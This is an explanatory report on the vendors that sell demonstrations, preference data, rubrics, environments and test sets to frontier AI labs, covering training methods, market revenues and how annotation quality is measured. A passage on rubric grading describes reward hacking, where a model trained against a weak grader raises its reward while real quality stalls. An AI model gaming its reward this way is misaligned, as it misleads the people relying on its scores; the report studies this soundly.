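# The companies that supply human feedback and tests to frontier AI labs

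## What labs buy from people and how it enters a model

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general AI models. They buy much of the human judgement that shapes those models from data vendors, which include Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake, Turing and micro1. Data vendors produce training data, ratings, tasks or tests for AI developers, mostly through contractors. These contractors include doctors, lawyers, programmers and social workers, some of whom do the work in the evening after another job.

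A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, acquires its abilities in two stages. In pre-training, the lab adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a vast collection of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and what tasks it can do, and most of the human work that labs buy goes into this stage. Post-training can make a large difference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights but only pre-training.

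Labs buy written demonstrations, preference comparisons, rubrics, reinforcement learning environments and test sets. One vendor often sells several of these. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, an investor's profile of that company, describes how it supplies example answers, comparisons with the rater's reasons attached, and rubrics.

### Written demonstrations

A demonstration is a prompt (the text a user sends the model) and a good answer written by a person. The lab trains the model to predict that answer word by word, much as in pre-training, but the text now shows the behaviour the lab wants. This is usually called supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, hired through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, and built a demonstration set of about 13,000 prompts.

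Demonstrations are slow to produce because someone has to write every answer. They also teach only by imitation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that this training penalises any departure from the written text, without distinguishing an invented fact from a harmless synonym.

### Preference comparisons

In a preference comparison, a person looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This takes less effort than writing an answer, and it works for tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't easily produce one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each choice took them three to five seconds. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated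 robot to do a backflip.

A model in training produces far more attempts than people could ever compare, so the lab first uses the choices to build a reward model. This is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, and P is the probability that a person prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins.

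Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each choice, the lab uses the formula to compute the probability that the person would pick the answer they did, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the error. The error is 0.31 if the reward model scored the chosen answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average error over the whole collection, which pushes the scores of preferred answers up and those of rejected answers down. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so their absolute level means nothing. In both papers, OpenAI shifted the scores afterwards so that human-written answers averaged zero.

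The lab then uses the reward model's scores to train the main model by reinforcement learning. The main model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for 33,000 prompts. Their raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers.

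The reward in these papers was the score minus a penalty:

reward = r - β log(p/p0)

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to its own answer, p0 is the probability the model gave that answer before this stage began, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers unlike any the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores for such answers are a poor guide to what people would say.

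Stiennon and colleagues ran this procedure on summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-weight model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only on demonstrations. Labs have changed much of the procedure since these papers were published, but they still buy comparisons.

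### Rubrics

A comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not why, so the reward model can infer the wrong reason. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article in The Verge, gives the example of models that learn to tell users they have made an excellent point, which is easier than learning to check facts against reliable sources.

A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria for grading an answer to one task. Some criteria carry negative weights, for things the answer should not do. The best public examples come from HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025. *Feeding the machine* describes a HealthBench prompt about an unresponsive neighbour, whose rubric gives credit for advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, along with 16 other criteria. People who write rubrics told The Verge that a single one can easily take ten hours or more. People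 in the data industry also said that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. That figure is rough at best, because labs keep such details private and vendors have reason to exaggerate demand.

Several people can work on a single task of this kind. El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper, followed Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa who works for Mercor after hours. Her team of 40 contractors writes prompts from fictional cases. In one, the model has to write the social history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan, and is given interview notes, school records and a medical report. Another team reviews what the model produces.

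People write the criteria, but they cannot grade every answer a model gives in training, so another language model usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Ordinary code can sometimes do this instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that a program can check exactly, such as whether the answer gives the right time or option letter, from those that require understanding language.

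### Reinforcement learning environments

For tasks that involve using a computer rather than writing an answer, vendors build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or programs where a model attempts them. An environment might copy DoorDash's ordering site, Salesforce's customer database, or one company's internal software. The model clicks and types through a task, an automatic check at the end scores the result, and the lab resets the environment for the next attempt.

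This first worked well in programming, because code can be run against tests. In other fields, choosing what to check takes more thought. If the task is to send an email, a check that the message went out is easy to write, but it also passes a message sent to the wrong person with the wrong attachment. Aakash Sabharwal, Scale's vice-president of engineering, told The Verge that a check has to cover more of the actions along the way.

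An environment is the place where the model acts, and a rubric is one way of grading what it did there. They are different products, but they are often used together. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Scale AI, shows that an automatic check is mathematically the simplest rubric, with one criterion of weight 1 that the answer either meets or fails.

### Test sets

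A test set is a collection of tasks that the lab keeps out of training and uses only to measure a finished model. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so that no customer whose prompts were in the test set had contributed to the training data. HealthBench is a much larger test set. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes it, HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria, produced by 262 physicians from 60 countries. A subset called HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for models. OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical tasks, together with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

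### One task from prompt to reward

In an invented example, a clinician writes a prompt about a 71-year-old man on a blood thinner who fell and hit his head two hours ago. He has a headache but seems fine, and his daughter asks whether he can sleep it off. The clinician then writes six criteria and assigns points to each. The model produces two answers, and the grader marks each one against the criteria.

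| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to take him to an emergency department now | +10 | met | not met |
| Explains that the blood thinner raises the risk of bleeding in the skull | +7 | met | met |
| Names vomiting, confusion and drowsiness as danger signs | +5 | met | met |
| Tells her to bring the name of the medicine and the time of the last dose | +3 | not met | not met |
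| Recommends ibuprofen or aspirin for the headache | -7 | not met | not met |
| Says that watching him at home overnight is enough | -8 | not met | met |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, gives a formula that turns such marks into a reward between 0 and 1. The reward is the points for the positive criteria that the answer meets plus the points for the negative criteria that it avoids, divided by the points for all criteria, which here total 40. Minus signs are ignored throughout. Answer A earns 22 points for what it includes and 15 for what it avoids, so its reward is 37/40, or 0.925. Answer B earns 12 and 7, so its reward is 19/40, or 0.475.

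Gunjal and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt and used an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each answer by how far its reward is from the group's average. If the group contained only A and B, the average would be 0.70, with A 0.225 above it and B 0.225 below. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the words of A more likely and those of B less likely. The rubric never appears in the prompt, so the clinicians' standards reach the model only through these adjustments, repeated over thousands of prompts.

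The training therefore depends on the grader's marks. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with the majority view of three stronger models on 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and common choice, agreed with the majority on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly gave credit on 10.3%. GPT-OSS-120B did better, agreeing on 92.1% and wrongly giving credit on 4.8%. They then trained a model against each grader. Under the weaker grader, the reward kept rising while the score from the three stronger models levelled off. All three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria that the weaker grader had newly credited at the start of training, and 65% by the end. Under the better grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Many of the errors involved criteria with two parts, like the fourth one in the table, where a grader may give the 3 points to an answer that mentions the medicine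 but omits the time of the last dose.

A better grader does not make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. The main runs used a small open model with 7 billion weights, so the exact rates may differ at a frontier lab. The same problem would probably occur there, because any model trained on a rubric is rewarded only for what the rubric mentions.

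### The same task as a test

The clinician could have written the same prompt and criteria for a test. The lab would then keep them out of the training data, give the prompt to the finished model, and have the grader score the answer. The lab would record the score in a table of results, but wouldn't use it to update the model's weights.

The arithmetic usually differs a little. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes HealthBench's method. Each criterion is worth between -10 and +10 points. The scorer adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, divides by the total of the positive points alone, and raises any result below zero to zero. Answer A gets 22/25, or 0.88. Answer B gets (12 - 8)/25, or 0.16, which looks far worse than its training reward of 0.475, but the order of the two answers is the same. The training formula starts every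 answer at 0.375, the credit a blank page would earn for doing no harm, and the comparison within the group cancels out that credit.

The test can be harsh. In a real case from the same paper, a clinician describes a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first two sentences and takes away 10 for failing to say so. The answer, from the authors' own product, earned 7 points for recommending fluids but never mentioned calling for help. Its total was -3, which counts as a score of zero.

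Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench for both training and testing. They set aside 1,000 of its conversations as a test and trained on 3,500 of the others. A model trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8% on the test conversations, compared with 23.9% for one trained on a grader's overall mark without any rubric. The physicians had written both sets in the same way, and the test set differed only in that the researchers kept it out of training. If a test task gets into the training data, it no longer measures what it did before.

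### From image labels to rubrics

The trade began with simpler work. Around 2010, researchers training early image recognition systems used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where thousands of people did small tasks for pennies, to label pictures of dogs and cats. Other companies organised such crowds for business customers. One was founded in 2007 as Dolores Labs and later renamed CrowdFlower, then Figure Eight. Appen, an Australian annotation company, bought it in 2019. Self-driving cars then created more demand, which Scale AI met with Remotasks, a platform where workers used partly automatic software to draw boxes around stop signs and traffic cones.

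After the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, the labs wanted people to rate chatbot answers. Scale supplied many of those ratings. Surge AI, which the data scientist Edwin Chen had started with his own money, became the other large supplier by recruiting more selectively. As the chatbots improved, raters needed medical training to tell good medical advice from bad, and even expert ratings tended to produce answers that sounded more expert without being reliable enough to use. Then models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed how far reinforcement learning could go in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the result. Law, finance and medicine have no such check, so labs began to pay professionals to write criteria for judging answers. The change also brought in new suppliers. In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor, then an automated recruitment agency, for 1,200 software engineers.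 Mercor found them, heard their complaints about missed pay, and decided to work with the labs directly.

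## The market: sellers, buyers and prices

Within two years of that request, Mercor and Scale were competing for the same customers. Such overlaps are common among data vendors. The term here covers companies that produce something new for their customers, so it excludes publishers that license their existing articles to labs.

### Kinds of vendor

In a managed service, the lab describes the data it wants, and the vendor finds the workers, writes their instructions, runs the software they work in, checks the results and delivers the finished product. Scale and Surge mostly work this way. Scale runs the Outlier platform for language-model work, and Surge has a subsidiary, Data Annotation. Snorkel AI, which Stanford researchers founded in 2019, once sold software and now supplies finished datasets and environments. Snorkel's experts devise tasks and rubrics while AI models do much of the checking,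 according to *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

A marketplace for experts mainly sells access to people. The vendor finds and vets them, and the lab pays for their time and may direct the work itself. Mercor, Handshake and micro1 all started in recruitment. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reports that Mercor first connected freelance programmers in India with American companies. Handshake ran a job site for college graduates, according to *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* in The Information. micro1 had an automated interviewer called Zara. The TechCrunch article *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR* (Kene-Okafor, 2025) reports that Zara now vets applicants for expert work.

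Companies that build environments need programmers more than raters, since most of their work is writing software. Mercor bought one such startup, Deeptune, in July 2026. Evaluation companies sell tests or the results of running them. In April 2025, Scale launched an evaluation product that finds a model's weaknesses and identifies where more training data, which Scale also sells, would help. Surge has published more than a dozen of its own tests in fields such as law, medicine and programming.

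Most of the large vendors now fit more than one of these descriptions. Mercor sells expert labour, environments and evaluations, and micro1 sells expert labour and environments. Turing competes with them. *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* (2026), an update from Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, lists Turing alongside Handshake, Mercor, Scale, Surge and micro1.

### From request to payment

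*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) notes that labs and vendors negotiate case by case and keep most of their contracts private. Terms therefore vary widely, but a hypothetical order from a lab can show the usual steps.

A lab asks several vendors for 2,000 medical tasks, each with a prompt and a rubric written by a practising doctor. The request lists the specialties, format and deadline. It may also set a difficulty level, such as requiring that the lab's current model miss at least half the points. One vendor has a few doctors write a pilot batch of 50 tasks. The lab's researchers read them, try them on a model and send back comments, and the vendor rewrites its instructions to the doctors. If the lab is satisfied, it signs for the full order. The vendor delivers in batches, and the lab inspects a sample of each before accepting the batch or returning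 it for repair. The vendor invoices for accepted tasks or hours worked, depending on the contract.

The pilot eases a problem that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the verification paradox. A buyer cannot judge data without examining it, but a buyer who has examined it can copy it, and then has less reason to pay. When the lab commissions new work, the vendor risks having only the 50 pilot tasks copied, because the other 1,950 do not exist yet. The lab, however, cannot be sure that the same doctors will write the rest.

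### How vendors set prices

Suppose each task takes ten hours, a realistic time for a rubric, and the doctor earns $100 an hour, or $1,000 per task. Kene-Okafor cites micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, as saying that many of its experts earn close to that hourly rate. A vendor that keeps a third of what it bills would charge $1,500 per task, or $3 million for the order.

If the contract is per hour plus a margin, the lab pays $150 for every hour worked, so its bill rises to $1,800 per task if the tasks take twelve hours instead of ten. With a price per task, the lab still pays $1,500, but the vendor owes the doctor $1,200 and keeps $300 instead of $500. Rejected work also reduces the vendor's profit more under this contract. If the tasks take ten hours as planned but the lab rejects a tenth of them after the vendor has paid the doctors, the vendor collects $2.7 million, has spent $2 million,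 and keeps $700,000 instead of the $1 million it expected.

A commissioned dataset is new data made to one buyer's specification. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that vendors typically price this work as consultants do, with an hourly rate for the experts and an extra charge for coordination, curation and checking. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that his company instead charges for the data and not the labour, which he said lets it pay experts more without giving up its margin. If the contract lets the vendor sell the same data again, the vendor can spread its costs across several buyers. A dataset that cost $2 million in pay loses $1 million if one lab buys it for $1 million, but earns $1 million if three labs each pay that price.

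A licence gives the buyer the right to use data that someone else already owns, usually for a limited time. News Corp's licence to OpenAI is worth more than $250 million over five years, and Reddit's licence to Google is worth $60 million a year. Most licences let the owner sell the same data to others, and exclusive licences cost more. Some licences are priced per unit. HarperCollins licensed books for $5,000 a title, which it split equally with the author, and video footage has been licensed for $1 to $4 a minute.

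Data vendors have recently begun to buy licences themselves, to get raw material for environments. micro1 plans to spend $1 billion over twelve months on other companies' internal records, with money from Citi and Hercules Capital (Constantin, 2026, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*). It wants operating procedures, customer databases, project histories and records of how teams reached decisions. It offers more than $100,000 for a qualifying partnership, more than $500,000 for large datasets or continuing work with several teams, and more than $1 million for highly unusual data. The companies that supply the data keep ownership of it and can review samples before micro1 uses anything.

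Inc. Russia's summary of a Business Insider report describes three arrangements that micro1 makes with companies. It may remove confidential details from a company's records and license the data to a lab. It may also freeze the records at a certain date and deliver them as a simulation in which a model has to continue the work from there. In the third arrangement, the company tries out an unfinished AI agent and micro1 collects the company's comments. The recruitment firm VanHack received offers from micro1 and Mercor and chose micro1, to which it gave its Slack messages, internal documents and customer records. Neither side disclosed the price. Prices are rarely public, but in the Spirit Airlines bankruptcy micro1 bid $12.5 million for part of the airline's operating data, against Google's offer of $10 million, according to Ámbito's *Ali Ansari y Micro1*.

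### What the revenue figures measure

No audited accounts of the large private vendors are public. Their revenue figures come from chief executives, documents shown to investors, unnamed insiders and outside estimates. Revenue often means different things in these sources.

Gross revenue is everything customers pay a vendor. Net revenue, as the industry uses the term, is what remains after the vendor pays its contractors. Accounting rules allow either figure to be reported as revenue, depending on the vendor's role. A company that controls a service before passing it to the customer reports the full amount, while one that only arranges for someone else to provide it reports just its fee. If a customer pays $1,500 for a task and $1,000 of that goes to the contractor, the first company would report $1,500 and the second $500.

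A run rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and the press often calls it annualised revenue. It is easy to confuse with annual recurring revenue (ARR), which properly means income from subscriptions that customers are expected to renew. News reports also use ARR for data vendors, although a lab that orders 2,000 medical tasks has not committed to ordering more.

The same confusion affects revenue figures for the vendors' customers. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion below a widely cited figure of $70 billion, and AI stocks fell. Newcomer's *Competing ARR Estimates & Fuzzy Valuation Math in the Spotlight* attributes the gap to the difference between gross and net revenue. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI had been leaving out the partners' share.

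| Vendor | Latest figure | Period | What it measures | Who says so | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion | November 2026 | Gross run rate | Its chief executive, in NDTV | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion | Published April 2026, probably older | Run rate, gross or net not stated | Estimate in Sacra | About $29 billion, June 2025 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | Year's revenue, gross or net not stated | Press reports, in Kene-Okafor | About $24 billion, an estimate by Forbes |
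| Handshake | $1.1 billion | April 2026 | Gross run rate | Estimate in Sacra | $3.5 billion, 2022 |
| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million | September 2026 | Run rate | The company, in CNA | $3.5 billion, September 2026 |
| micro1 | $300 million | April 2026 | Run rate, gross or net not stated | Estimate in Sacra | $4 billion, 2026 |
| Turing | $300 million | 2024 | Gross or net not stated | Estimate in Sacra | $2.2 billion |

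The valuations of Mercor, Scale and Surge come from NDTV, micro1's from Ámbito, Snorkel's from CNA, and the other two from Sacra. Scale's valuation dates from Meta's purchase of 49% of the company.

Several rows should be read with caution. Sacra reports that Scale's run rate grew 97% in a year to $1.5 billion, which implies about $760 million a year earlier. Press reports put Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million, so the $1.5 billion figure probably dates from well before April 2026. It may predate the Meta deal, after which OpenAI and Google DeepMind reportedly stopped buying from Scale. The figures for Surge and Turing are almost two years old, in a market where micro1 grew from about $7 million to over $100 million during 2025. micro1's numbers also come largely from Ansari, who told the Los Angeles Times in February 2026 that the run rate had reached $200 million (*AI’s latest 20-something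 billionaire got his start at L.A. garage sales*).

The Information and Sacra give independent figures for Handshake's recent revenue that roughly agree. Two people familiar with the company's finances told The Information that AI training was bringing in nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million in January 2026. For the year before, The Information reports $5 million to $10 million and Sacra about $245 million, probably because Sacra counts the whole company, including the old job site.

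### What Mercor keeps of each $100

Mercor's finances are the best known, because financial documents reached the press while it was seeking investors. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts its gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. A Chinese summary of the report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. At that rate, contractors received roughly $410 million of the $614 million and Mercor kept about $205 million.

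Bloomberg reached a similar result by another method. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* cites its finding that contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills, and that the company pays them more than $4 million a day. Paying that amount every day for a year would total at least $1.46 billion, or 73% of the $2 billion run rate Mercor claimed at the time. This is slightly above Bloomberg's range, but close enough given how rounded the figures are.

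Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, which here are mostly contractors' pay. Applied to $100 of billing, the published margins give these amounts:

| Vendor and period | Direct costs | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor, 2025 | $73 | $27 |
| Mercor, second quarter of 2026 | $67 | $33 |
| Mercor's forecast for 2027 | $54 | $46 |
| Mercor's forecast for 2030 | $44 | $56 |
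| Handshake, April 2026, estimate in Sacra | $59 | $41 |

Mercor's figures are in 茄子's summary. Mercor's forecasts assume that it grows and changes what it sells, and a company looking for investors has good reason to be optimistic about both. Sacra estimates that Handshake has about $450 million of net revenue from $1.1 billion gross, or about $41 of each $100. That probably overstates the share its data business keeps, because both totals include Handshake's job site, which has no contractors to pay. If the job site still earns about $240 million, the data business keeps about $210 million of $860 million, or about $24 of each $100.

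The $33 that Mercor keeps still has to cover staff, offices and inference (running AI models). PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that the company spends three times as much on inference as on its employees' salaries. Mercor had about 400 full-time staff in July. If each earns $200,000, which is only a guess, salaries cost $80 million a year and inference $240 million. At a run rate of $2 billion, together they take $16 of each $100 billed, leaving about $17 for everything else. That would be consistent with Bloomberg's report that Mercor has been profitable since its launch, although some of the inference may already be included in the direct costs.

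The $3 billion figure comes from a post by Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, on 10 November 2026, when the company announced its new funding. It is one month's gross sales, $250 million, multiplied by twelve. Monthly sales can rise with one large order and fall when a lab finishes a project. Even if Mercor had billed $250 million in every month of the second half, its revenue for 2026 would be $2.1 billion. If it still pays out two thirds of its sales, it would keep about $1 billion of the $3 billion a year.

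The growth looks real, because the separate figures are consistent. A run rate of $1 billion in early spring is about $83 million a month, and $2 billion in June is about $167 million. Monthly revenue rising from the first level to the second would add up to roughly the documented $614 million. Mercor had also told investors to expect $2.8 billion by the end of 2026.

Investors put $750 million into Mercor at a valuation of $20 billion, Reuters reported in an item carried by CNA (2026). The valuation is less than seven times Mercor's gross revenue run rate but about twenty times what it keeps after paying contractors. Snorkel's valuation is ten times its run rate, so Mercor looks cheaper on gross figures, but the comparison could easily reverse once Mercor's contractor pay is subtracted. Some valuations rest on very little revenue, gross or net. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge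 AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a Chinese vendor with just $30 million in orders.

### What the labs spend

Gross revenue is the right measure of what labs spend on human data, since the lab pays the whole bill. The most reliable public figure is again Mercor's. In the first half of 2026, about 91% of its revenue, or about $559 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general models that other products build on.

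Estimates of the whole market's size differ widely. According to Inc. Russia's summary of Business Insider, the research firm Gartner put spending on data for AI at less than $1 billion in 2025 and expects almost $6.5 billion in 2027. In December 2025 Ansari told TechCrunch that the market for human data was worth $10 billion to $15 billion a year and would reach nearly $100 billion within two years.

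Adding up the vendors' revenues gives a rough check on both estimates. Around the turn of 2026, the most recent figures were $1.5 billion for Scale, $1.2 billion for Surge, $550 million for Handshake, over $450 million for Mercor, $300 million for Turing and $100 million for micro1. The total is $4.1 billion, more than four times Gartner's number and less than half the low end of Ansari's range. Gartner must be counting something narrower, because Surge alone reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024. Ansari could be right only if smaller vendors and the labs' own hiring added at least another $6 billion, which seems a lot.

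His forecast for the end of 2027 depends on customers who buy little so far. He expects ordinary large companies to raise their spending on evaluations and human data from nothing to at least a quarter of their product budgets, and robotics firms to buy recordings of household tasks on a huge scale. Such companies may well become important buyers, but his business would benefit if investors believed the forecast.

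The latest figures in the revenue table add up to about $7.8 billion a year, which is already more than Gartner expects for 2027. But the sum mixes full-year figures with figures based on single months, and it includes sales to customers other than labs, such as the US Department of Defense, which buys from Scale. It also counts some money twice because vendors buy from each other. When Scale paid Mercor for engineers in 2024 and then billed a lab for their work, both companies' gross revenue included the same hours. The figures for Surge and Turing, however, are old, which probably makes the sum too low.

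Another method multiplies the amount of work ordered by its price. For example, labs reportedly order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. At the $1,500 each assumed earlier, 10,000 rubrics would cost $15 million and 100,000 would cost $150 million. A lab could therefore plausibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but the range remains wide because the number of rubrics is only roughly known, the price varies by field, and errors in the two compound.

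Public figures don't allow a reliable comparison between the labs' spending on human data and their spending on computing power, which would help show how much the data matters to them. Vendors' revenue covers data for many models, including experiments that never became products, so dividing it by the cost of the one run that trained a released model makes human data look too expensive. Dividing it by everything the labs and their partners spend on data centres makes it look too cheap, because those buildings also serve paying users. A fair ratio would divide one lab's payments to vendors by its own computing costs for training over the same year, but labs have generally kept both numbers private.

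## What quality means and how it is measured

When a lab inspects a sample of a delivered batch, "quality" can mean reliability, accuracy or validity. Reliability is how closely judgements would match those of another rater, or of the same rater on another day. Accuracy is how often judgements are right, where a right answer exists. Validity is how well a judgement captures what the lab wants.

The rubric for the man who hit his head while on a blood thinner includes a criterion about bleeding in the skull. If two doctors both mark it as met, their marking is reliable, and if the answer does explain that risk, their marking is also accurate. Validity depends on whether rewarding such explanations produces a model that gives safer advice, which reliable and accurate marking doesn't establish.

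Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) give an invented case in *TRUST* that separates validity from accuracy and agreement between raters. Two models calculate a stroke-risk score for a 58-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat, and both reach the correct total of 2. One works through the scoring rules. The other confuses the man's age with his weight, skips a rule, and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test instead of reading it in the notes. A rater who marks both totals correct is accurate, and any other rater would agree. But if the lab wants a model that can be trusted with the next patient, judging only the total is a poor test, because the second model would miss high blood pressure in anyone whose kidney test was normal.

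### When agreement misleads

Agreement between annotators is easy to measure because it needs no answer key, so it is often used as a measure of overall quality. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) shows how this can mislead. Trainee linguists marked evaluative language, meaning words that express a judgement, in texts from several fields. They agreed with one another most on texts about entertainment, but their agreement with a senior researcher on those texts was among the lowest. If the senior researcher's reading is right, the trainees had largely made the same mistakes.

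Some quality checks have this weakness built in. *RAVEL* (2026), a test of writing by language models, had 36 writing experts score the texts, two per text, and then had the five who had agreed most with the others re-check everything. This selects the most typical raters, who are the best only if the majority is usually right.

Disagreement can be just as misleading. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors on whether an answer met a criterion. Nearly all cases had two doctors, and the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Little of this disagreement seems to come from a few careless doctors. Differences between individual doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

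Missing information affected agreement more than medical uncertainty did. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where medicine itself has no settled answer, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as for the clear cases. If a prompt about a fall doesn't say whether the patient takes a blood thinner, two competent doctors can make different assumptions and give different marks. The vendor should then fix the prompt rather than try to correct the doctors.

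But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The study could not measure how much of the rest comes from doctors being inconsistent with themselves, because no doctor marked the same case twice. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-read a borderline breast biopsy repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Ordinary preference comparisons may be even less stable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between chatbot answers and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. This suggests that many of the choices were weak, although forgetting which of two unfamiliar texts one preferred doesn't mean one had no preference.

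### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who tossed coins would still agree on about half their comparisons. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960, which now bears the name Cohen's kappa. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers:

| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
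| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.75. Rater 1 picks A 60% of the time and rater 2 does so 55% of the time. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, both would pick A in 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of the pairs and both would pick B in 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, which makes chance agreement 0.51. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

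kappa = (0.75 - 0.51)/(1 - 0.51) = 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By a widely used convention, 0.49 counts as moderate.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, because chance agreement rises when one answer is much more common than the other. The HealthBench doctors agreed on 77.5% of cases, slightly more than the two raters above. But they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 65% of cases, and kappa is roughly 0.36. A vendor's report of "78% agreement" is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the share of each answer.

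### How far experts agree

Published agreement rates among experts range from about 70% to almost 100%, largely because the experts were doing different tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. Experts compared finished pieces of work, such as reports and slide decks, without knowing who or what had made them. A comparison took more than an hour on average. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin et al., 2026) presents a similar test from Google DeepMind, but its experts marked each piece of work against narrow pass-or-fail criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), a test in law and finance, experts reviewed criteria that someone else had written and said whether each was accurate, relevant and well constructed.

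| Source | What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which whole piece of work is better | 71% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a medical answer meets a criterion | 77.5% |
| *PRBench* | Whether another expert's criterion is justified | 93.9% |
| Singh and colleagues | Whether a piece of work meets a narrow criterion | 99.8% |

The 99.8% should be discounted somewhat because each criterion stated the value or property to look for, so the experts mostly had to check whether it was there. The researchers also kept only the criteria with higher weights, to concentrate on facts, figures and structure. The 93.9% is limited because approving a criterion is easier than thinking of it. Two lawyers who wrote rubrics separately might produce quite different lists, even if each would accept the other's.

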